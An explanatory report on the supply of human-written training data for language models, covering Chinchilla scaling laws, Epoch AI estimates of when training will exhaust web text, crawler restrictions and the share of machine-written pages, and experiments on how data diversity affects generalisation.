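# Human-generated data and AI progress: whether the supply can sustain general capability gains, and what systems learn about people from it

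## What is human-generated training data, and why does its amount matter?

Human-generated training data are records of human activity that machine-learning systems learn from, such as web pages, books, computer code, photographs, card payments and heart-rate traces. The general-purpose systems behind chatbots learn mainly from text, most of which was written for other people to read. More specialised systems learn from purchases, faces or movement.

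Such data raise two questions. Are they plentiful and varied enough to keep supporting gains in general capability, and if not, what can be used instead? And what do systems trained on them learn about human behaviour beyond the task their developers intended?

### How a model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, a program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, on average about 0.8 of an English word each. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token the writer actually used more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

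The loss measures how far the predictions miss. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. In the notation of Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, the loss over a passage is the average

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

with T the number of predictions. A probability of 0.9 for the right token costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so the expensive errors are the confident ones. Developers usually quote the figure for text that the model has not seen. Some quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss: a perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking evenly among six tokens.

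Losses from different developers are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's software splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model is no better.

All of this describes pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives the full recipe for a family of six open models. The largest model first trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. It then trained on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, still predicting the next token but in much longer passages. In post-training, the model attempted tasks in settings such as a search engine or a simulated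 conversation, software scored the outcomes, and training made the successful behaviour more likely (reinforcement learning). In the last round of post-training, the model learned to imitate demonstrations.

About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens that the K2 Team prepared for that recipe were synthetic, meaning that other models had produced or rewritten them. A recent model's token count therefore doesn't measure how much human-written text went into its training.

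Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disagree about how much of a system's ability comes from pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning at all, the stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Arguments from loss, including the ones below, are therefore about the pretrained model.

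### The kinds of human data

Five kinds of record do most of the work, and one example of each gives the flavour:

- Written text and code: a forum thread in which one programmer posts a broken function and another posts the repair.
- Images and video: a holiday photograph with the caption that its owner typed underneath.
- Payments and clicks: a line in a bank's log with the time, the amount and the shop for one card purchase.
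- Biometric and sensor records: a night of heart-rate readings from a watch.
- Ratings of model answers: a worker reads two replies to the same question and marks the better one.

People write forum posts and captions to communicate with others. Card payments and heart-rate readings are behavioural data, which records what people did and is not written for a reader. Ratings are also behavioural data, because the system receives a person's choice but not the reasons for it. They are used mainly in post-training.

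Text is where researchers have worked out most carefully what an extra unit of data is worth.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

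L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because human writing is not entirely predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit. Each penalty shrinks towards zero as its own quantity grows and is unaffected by the other quantity, so a bigger model does not reduce the data penalty.

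As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens. The D that minimises L under that constraint grows as compute raised to the power a/(a + b), which is close to one half because the fitted a and b are close to each other. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this power in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. A hundred times the compute therefore needs roughly ten times the data. The scaling law that developers had relied on since 2020, by Kaplan and other colleagues, put the power at 0.27, which implies about three and a half times the data for the same increase in compute.

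The difference was easy to test. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues spent the same compute on a model a quarter of the size, Chinchilla, with 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. They also projected what larger compute-optimal models would need:

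| Parameters | Compute (operations) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 20.2 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 216.2 trillion |

The bottom row shows how a result about efficiency turned into a worry about supply, since people have written only so much text.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants behind it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods in the original paper, because the fitting software had stopped too early. The new constants bring the ratio back to about 20. In *Evaluating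 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives, but correcting them hardly changes the ratio.

### What doubling the data buys

With the constants of the refit, the formula reads

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024. Raising 15 trillion to the power 0.3658 gives about 66,000, and dividing 2085.43 by that gives a data penalty of 0.0316. For 30 trillion tokens, the penalty is 0.0245. The second 15 trillion tokens, about 12 trillion words, therefore lower the loss by 0.0071, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the right token by 0.7%. Each doubling of the data cuts the remaining penalty by 22%, so halving it takes about 6.7 times the data.

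A fixed stock of text also sets a floor. Suppose that a developer has a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and then gets a hundred times the compute:

| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.0323 | 0.0316 | 1.8811 |
| 100× compute, more of both | 10 trillion | 150 trillion | 0.0145 | 0.0136 | 1.8453 |
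| 100× compute, no new text | 100 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.0065 | 0.0316 | 1.8553 |
| Unlimited compute, no new text | infinite | 15 trillion | 0 | 0.0316 | 1.8488 |

The loss in the second row is lower than the loss in the last. In other words, a developer who could find 150 trillion tokens would reach a loss that no model of any size could reach on 15 trillion. Growth in compute still helps the developer who is short of text, but it helps less and less, and then it stops. (The formula treats every token as new. Going over the same text again is a partial way round the limit.)

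These decimals are uncertain. The fitted runs stop at about 500 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is thirty times that. The standard error on E alone is 0.03, about as large as the entire data penalty at 15 trillion tokens. With the original 2022 constants, the data penalty would be 0.0724 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.0594 at 30 trillion, so doubling the data would reduce it by 0.013 instead of 0.007. The form of the equation may also need revision. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a revised formula that cuts the error by more than half when predicting the effect of more data on one large collection of training runs. But on the farthest extrapolation from that collection, the two formulas do about equally badly. It seems much safer to conclude that more data keeps helping by shrinking amounts, and that a fixed stock of data puts a floor under the loss, than to rely on the third decimal place.

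Even a difference as small as 0.007 can matter. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as OpenAI's models enter a window of loss only 0.02 wide, between about 0.68 and 0.70. That scale uses different text and different tokens, so its numbers cannot be compared with the ones above.

### Training past the optimum

"Compute-optimal" means achieving the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. This measure leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which is considerable for a popular product. Besiroglu and colleagues explain that developers usually respond by choosing a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, and training it on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. This practice, called overtraining, is now normal.

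Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than they did in 2020. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of about 1.7 for GPT-3, from 2020, and about 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 2024. The K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 22 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025, and recent models had reached 20 times the Chinchilla figure.

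Such comparisons depend on which parameters are counted, because many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, at 15.5 tokens per parameter counting all one trillion parameters, and at 484 counting only the 32 billion active for each token. The growth figure uses active parameters.

Because of overtraining, small models can now require as much data as large ones. Under the 2022 rule, a small model needed little text, and only the builders of the very largest models had reason to worry about running out. Now a model that fits on a home computer can be trained on as many tokens as a flagship model. By the refitted formula, this is a poor way to lower the loss. At 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the model penalty is about 0.17, more than five times the data penalty. Developers accept this because training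 on more tokens is a one-time cost, while a larger model costs more every time somebody uses it.

### Amount and breadth

D in the formula is a count. Nothing in it records what the tokens are about.

Yet how much a token helps depends on the text it comes from. Cagnetta and colleagues use two measurements of the text to predict how fast the loss falls as the amount of data grows. One is how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as more of the preceding passage becomes available, and the other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance. Links between distant words are weak, and in a small dataset the model can't distinguish them from sampling noise. With more data, the model can detect these links and use words further back. The predictions matched small models that the researchers trained on two very different collections, simple machine-written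 stories and Wikipedia articles. Nobody has yet shown the same for the mixtures that large developers use.

That work concerns the texture of text. A dataset also has breadth, which is how many subjects, tasks, kinds of source and kinds of people it covers. A card company may hold billions of payment records that show only what its customers bought, while a few shelves in a public library contain far less data but cover law, cookery, grief and plumbing. Loss can hide a lack of breadth because researchers often measure it on text similar to the training text. A model trained only on court judgments might predict further judgments very well but be useless with a recipe.

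In practice, developers consider more than loss when choosing their data. The K2 Team chose its pretraining mixture using predicted full-scale scores on a range of benchmarks, and the resulting mix was dominated by web data.

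## How much human text exists, and when would training use it up?

Web text makes up much of most pretraining mixtures, so estimates of the human supply start with the size of the web. The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 Epoch AI paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues. The first version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The 2024 version used a rebuilt model and moved the date to 2028. Anyone can redo the newer calculation by hand, and recent models give some evidence to test it against.

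### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured the share of pages in a large sample that contain each word, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median of their 100 estimates was also about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

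The rest is multiplication:

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from drawing each input at random from its range many times, and the ranges are lopsided. The index, for example, could be nearly five times the central estimate of 250 billion pages but is unlikely to be much less than half that estimate.

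| What the estimate covers | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web, which search engines can find | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Villalobos and colleagues used a different method for the whole web. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that amount by the number of internet users in every other year, and added up the years. This makes the very strong assumption that the average user has always written the same amount, and they use the result only as an upper bound.

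The stock of text grows slowly. Google's index, as measured by word frequencies, has stayed about the same size for a decade, although the number of internet users keeps rising. Perhaps old pages vanish as fast as new ones appear (studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year), or perhaps Google limits the size of its index. The paper's estimate for growth is between 0% and 10% a year. The exact rate matters little because training datasets have been growing much faster.

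### From raw text to usable text

Much web text is useless for training. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues draw on, a model did best on the top 10% of the raw crawl, and adding the rest gave no benefit over repeating that 10%. Other filters keep much more. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use 10% to 40% of the web text left after removing duplicates without much loss in performance.

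A developer can also train on the same text several times. Experiments suggested that repetition could increase a dataset's effective size by a factor of 3 to 15, but the high end requires far more passes than developers normally make, so the estimate caps the factor at 5.

After adjusting for data quality and repeated training on the same text, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If about 20% of the indexed web is good enough to train on, there are only about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and repetition multiplies that by about three.

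### Why 2028?

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the growth in demand for training text from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, or by 0.38 orders of magnitude (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48). The largest sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in just under four years.

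Compute may not grow fast enough to keep that up, so they made a second projection from the expected growth in compute, using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the number of operations in the largest training run, the dataset has

D = √(20C/6)

tokens. The forecast gives the two projections equal weight. The median crossing falls in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The largest run would then use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which by the formula means about 400 trillion tokens and a model with 20 trillion parameters.

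Overtraining brings the date forward, to 2027 with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter and to 2025 with a hundred times. The hundredfold case needs surprisingly little compute, about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations for a model with 150 billion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens. But no developer had reported a training set close to that size by the end of 2025. Developers have overtrained their large models much less than their small ones, as Villalobos and colleagues expected.

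The most useful thing about the model is what it implies for new supplies. If the usable stock turned out to be k times larger, the crossing would move back by

log₁₀(k)/0.38 years

Doubling the supply of text would delay the date when training uses it up by about ten months, and even a tenfold increase would delay it by only 2.6 years. The forecast could therefore be useful even if its estimate of the web's size is off by a factor of several. The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate, because if datasets grew half as fast, each of these delays would be twice as long.

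Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when training uses up the supply of human text. In the paper's toy model, training larger models on the same text could still bring gains equivalent to those from up to a hundredfold increase in compute.

### How the forecasts have done

The 2022 version assumed that good training text was a roughly even mix of filtered web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Because curated text is scarce, it estimated the whole stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Meta exceeded that in 2024, when it trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. According to Epoch AI, two findings raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections, which made the estimated stock of high-quality text about five times larger. Models can also train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by another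 factor of two to five.

The early forecast was wrong about supply, and the 2024 version may turn out to be wrong about demand, because open models have not kept up with the trend it projected.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes one of the largest recent training sets. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports a somewhat smaller one. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a newer and larger model than its *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), but one trained on fewer tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), from a developer that pays particular attention to Korean, and *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, report training sets at the lower end of the range.

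| Model | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | 15.5 |
| *GLM-5* | 28.5 |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 25 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, larger model | 33 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 |
| *K2-Horizon*, four mid-sized models | 22 |

If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 86 trillion two years later. At the end of those two years, DeepSeek used 33 trillion, 2.2 times as much as Llama 3. Open models had already reached that size by 2025, when Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3. If training sets for open models kept growing at the rate seen between Llama 3 and DeepSeek, they would not reach 300 trillion tokens until the early 2030s.

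The table leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not publish the size of their training sets and have more compute than the developers listed. It also covers only single training runs, while some developers keep training an existing model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the base model of Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens, this time including images and other media.

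Synthetic text also inflates these totals. The *K2-Horizon* set holds at most 12 trillion tokens of human writing, less than Llama 3's training set. Repeats inflate the count too. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) itemises a mixture of about 23 trillion tokens. One collection of real computer code in it has 428 billion tokens but counts as 1,284 billion because the developers used it three times. They used a collection of mathematical exercises five times.

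Token counts also depend on how text is split. *Motif 3* estimates that its 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other common ways of splitting text. About 70% of its corpus comes from data that NVIDIA released, and the German-English model also draws on NVIDIA's collections, so adding up the training sets of different models would count much of the same text twice.

New text arrives slowly by comparison. NVIDIA's update of its code from GitHub, the largest public host of software, added 173 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training set for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. Better sorting of old text can yield more, so the usable share of the web depends partly on how thoroughly developers search it. For *GLM-5*, the developers trained a classifier to find pages with rare factual knowledge among text that their ordinary filters had rated as mediocre.

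### Private messages, pictures and video

Most of what people write to each other is not on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on closed platforms by dividing the text on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, with Reddit as a check, by each platform's share of web traffic. The four results range from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. Because the results vary so widely, they trust the figure only to an order of magnitude.

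The estimate for private messages starts from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020, at 5.66 words each. It counts each message as 4.5 tokens, which gives a total stock of over a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. The conversion appears to multiply by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. Dividing gives about 7 tokens a message, so the total should be more than 50% larger.

All of this could raise the raw stock to about 3 quadrillion tokens, which the authors estimate would give developers another year and a half before training uses up the supply. They doubt that developers will get most of it. People wrote these messages without expecting anyone to train on them, so using them would be a serious breach of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. The average quality is also likely to be lower than on the web. Finally, the platforms belong to competing companies,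 so no single developer could combine their data. This last objection is weaker for a company such as Meta, which owns several of the largest platforms and also trains models.

Comparing images and video with text requires converting them into an equivalent number of text tokens. An image encoder may use hundreds of tokens for one picture, while an estimate based on information content puts the equivalent as low as three text tokens. The paper uses a middle value of 30, which puts ten years of the world's photographs at about 300 trillion tokens, somewhat less than the indexed web.

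The video estimate starts with YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours every minute, and is scaled up by YouTube's share of traffic to reach 1,350 trillion tokens. This total seems to be wrong, because it corresponds to 10 tokens per second of video and the stated rate is 30. At 30, the total would be about 4,000 trillion, eight times the indexed web. Even if all of it were usable, that would delay the crossing by only about two and a half years at the old growth rate. The rate of 30 is also probably too high. If most of the useful content is in the speech, a second of video holds at most 4 or 5 tokens.

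Astronomy and genomics produce far more data, equivalent at face value to about a million trillion tokens. But the data are noisy and repetitive, and it is unclear how much a language model would learn from them.

Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying people to write makes more sense for narrow subjects where a small amount of expert text helps a lot.

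### Blocked sites, lawsuits and missing questions

The 510 trillion tokens are text that a search engine can find, but developers don't necessarily have permission to copy it. Site owners have become less willing to allow copying since chatbots became popular.

A website can tell crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training sets. In a single year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5% of all the text in C4, one of the three sets, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

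By the formula above, losing 5% of the stock means training would use it up three weeks sooner, and losing 45% means about eight months sooner. Neither would be a disaster. The 28% seems more serious, because well-maintained sites such as newspapers are where new and reliable text appears. A model can lose a large fraction of its current reporting even if it loses only a small fraction of its tokens.

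A robots.txt file is only a request, and some crawlers ignore it. Text that a site has withdrawn also remains in older archives, where its legal status is often unclear. Some owners sell access to their text. In early 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for its users' posts. Large developers can afford such deals, but universities and small companies mostly cannot, so the amount of text an organization can use increasingly depends on its budget.

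The most expensive dispute so far has been over books. In June 2025 William Alsup, a US federal judge, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books in bulk, scan them and train on them. The ruling did not cover the millions of pirated copies the company had also kept. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

Books add little to the total, however. The average text in one collection that Villalobos and colleagues measured has about 587,000 characters, or roughly 136,000 tokens. A million such books would contain 0.14 trillion tokens, less than 1% of a recent training set. Developers buy books because they are long and edited, and they cover topics that few people write about online.

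Sometimes the supply shrinks because people write less. Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, was well suited to training because its pages combined a problem, several attempted solutions and votes on which one worked. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared activity there with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and on mathematics forums, where it was less helpful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites.

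Many of the missing questions probably now go to chatbots. The text still exists in the logs of the company that runs the chatbot, but nobody corrects wrong answers in public. The old answers remain available, but the discussion of software released since then is missing.

### How much of the web do models now write?

New pages are also less likely to be written by people. The most careful recent measurement is in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (Pew Research Center, 2026). They ran 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2021 and 2026 through a model trained to recognise text that AI has written or substantially edited. The model flagged 10% of a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026.

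That sample mixes old and new pages. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

The share also depends on who runs the site:

| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
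| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Very little of the web was machine-written in 2021, so the first row roughly shows the detector's false alarm rate. On commercial sites, the increase since then is far too large to be explained by false alarms. On university and government sites, the 2026 figures are within about half a percentage point of the 2021 figures.

The 35% is less certain than the 10%. Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code and that these are not a random subset of the web. News sites and blogs usually date their pages, and they may use AI more or less than other sites. However, Pew also cites *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, a 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues that used the Internet Archive and also found 35% for new material.

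The marketing company Graphite has a higher estimate, that AI now writes as many online articles as people do, according to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026). The two results need not conflict, because articles are only one kind of page, and probably the cheapest kind to mass-produce for search engines.

All of this lowers the already low rate at which new human text arrives, but it doesn't remove text that already exists. If the indexed web grows by 10% a year and models write a third of the additions, the stock of human text after four years would be about 12% smaller than if people had written all of them. Training would then use up the stock less than two months earlier.

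A developer who wants a model to know about events since 2022 has to train it on pages from a period when many are machine-written, and the detectors used to identify those pages make mistakes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filtering out mass-produced and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, a loss of variety from training on model output.

### The stock is not the same in every language

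About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but other estimates of the English share of the web run from 20% to 59%. If the true share is 20%, Common Crawl and perhaps Google are missing a large part of the web in other languages, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the stock of text could be up to 2.25 times as large as they estimated. Nearly all of the extra text would be in languages other than English, and at the rate they expect training datasets to grow, it would delay running out by about eleven months.

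A developer working mainly in a language other than English would reach the limits much sooner. Chinese makes up roughly 5% of Common Crawl. If the same share holds for the indexed web, there are about 25 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which 2.5 to 10 trillion would remain after filtering. A recent Chinese model trains on three to ten times that amount. The supply is larger than this estimate because much Chinese writing appears inside apps such as WeChat that outside crawlers cannot read. Access to that text depends on the company that owns the app.

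When a language has too little text, developers generally add English. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose planned pretraining mixture starts at 73% English and rises to 90% in the last stage. NVIDIA's multilingual data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* cover 11 languages besides English, each with tens of millions of speakers or a large published literature. Most of the world's several thousand languages have never had enough public text to train a general model without text from other languages.

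## Does variety of data make models more general, or only more data?

In September 2026, two researchers published a small experiment showing how much the choice of training text matters, a factor not included in the scaling law. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open language-model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training schedule) and one public text corpus, then trained models using combinations of recipe and corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger selection from crawls of the whole web.

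Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so the researchers scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They then calculated how much less compute a newer model recipe or corpus needed to match an older one. At 10¹⁹ operations, the reduction from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0-fold for the data and 3.7-fold for the models. Changing both together gave about a 15-fold reduction, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two.

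The amount of text can hardly explain the 12. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on just under 6 billion tokens, which is less text than even OpenWebText contains. The models differed in which text they trained on.

Better training text is not necessarily more varied, though. The Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary debates, did much worse than OpenWebText on the OLMES test. The researchers suspect this is because the test questions are in ordinary English web prose, and training on patents probably helps little with those. They expect the Pile to outperform OpenWebText at larger scale because it contains much more text.

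They also doubt that their main result carries over to large models. A small model has little spare capacity, so poor documents do it a lot of harm, while a large one may be able to absorb almost anything and still pick out what is useful. Much of the value of model research has also come from making huge training runs possible, which no test at 10¹⁹ operations can measure. *DataDecide* (2025), which compared 25 corpora, gives some idea of how well small comparisons hold up. When two corpora were compared, the one that ranked higher at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion, a roughly sevenfold increase in size, about 80% of the time.

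### Counting tasks instead of tokens

A proper test of breadth changes it while holding the amount of data fixed. That is easiest with artificial data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a single kind of puzzle. Each puzzle hides a list of eight numbers, w. The model receives up to 16 pairs (x, y) in which

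y = w · x + noise

and has to predict y for each new x from the pairs before it. Each w counts as one task. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in pretraining and kept the total at 128 million training sequences.

Two strategies work well on the training tasks. A model can memorise every w in the training set and work out which ones fit the pairs it is given. Or it can learn ridge regression, a general method for estimating any w from such pairs, including one that was not in the training set. Both strategies have exact formulas, so the researchers could check which one a model's predictions resembled.

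With up to about 64 tasks, the models behaved like memorisers and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards the general method. More sequences per task pushed the models further towards memorising until the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more sequences from the same tasks made the models better at new tasks.

Extra data can make a model narrower or more general, depending on how many tasks the data cover. Larger networks needed more tasks to become general, presumably because they have more room to memorise. This counts against the idea that size alone will produce generality. Stronger weight decay, a standard method of keeping parameter values small, reduced the number of tasks needed.

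The number of training tasks is a crude measure of their breadth. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training tasks all lay within a certain angle of one direction, and the test tasks lay on the opposite side. Models handled the test tasks only when the angle reached about 120 degrees, so that training covered well over half of the possible directions. Thousands of tasks within a narrow angle would not have been enough. The threshold seems robust. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found it again with less uniform training tasks, and it did not depend on which tasks the researchers used for testing.

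Image models show something similar. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) withheld certain combinations of familiar concepts from training. For instance, a model might see red cups and blue plates but no blue cups. Accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the missing combinations. Adding more images of the combinations already covered did not fix this, but including more distinct concepts in a dataset of the same size helped.

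Results with real language are less clear-cut. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) fixed the training text at 100,000 words and varied how many children it came from. Each doubling of the number of children clearly improved prediction of unseen text, by about 0.09 bits per word, but there was no clear change in scores on the main grammar test. With 250,000 words, the grammar gain was larger but still uncertain. The number of children explained 67% of the variance in the models' error, while a measure of differences in word frequency explained 93%. Some of the apparent benefit of variety may therefore come from training on vocabulary closer to that of the test.

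Resemblance is a problem for studies of grammar too. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) credits variety in the types of linguistic construction with helping models handle new combinations. For one construction, however, having a very similar one in the training data, such as "the beautiful five days", seemed to matter more.

### Rare facts and common methods

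Captioned photographs let researchers count how often a concept appears in training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests appeared in five training datasets, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that recognise or generate images. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in examples produced roughly the same improvement. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a particular bird adds five points of accuracy, the next five points require another 9,000 pictures. The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests.

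They also found that most concepts are rare, and that largely the same ones are rare in every dataset, although the datasets' makers collected and cleaned the data in very different ways. Another web crawl would mostly add more pictures of things that the last one covered well.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a related rule for language models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from subjects with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50, and used software to check whether the references were real. For the 16 models with a conventional design and a known size, they fitted

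quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation. On the steep part of the curve, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 0.08, and ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family. A model ten times larger can therefore make up for a literature several hundred times smaller. (S is a stand-in, since nobody outside the companies can count the training documents on each topic.)

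Frequency has a similar effect within individual languages, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025). The total amount of text also seems to matter. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared words that occur equally often in a corpus of 10 million words and in one of 100 million, and found that models learned the rare ones better from the larger corpus. This is probably because a model trained on more text can better interpret the sentences around a rare word.

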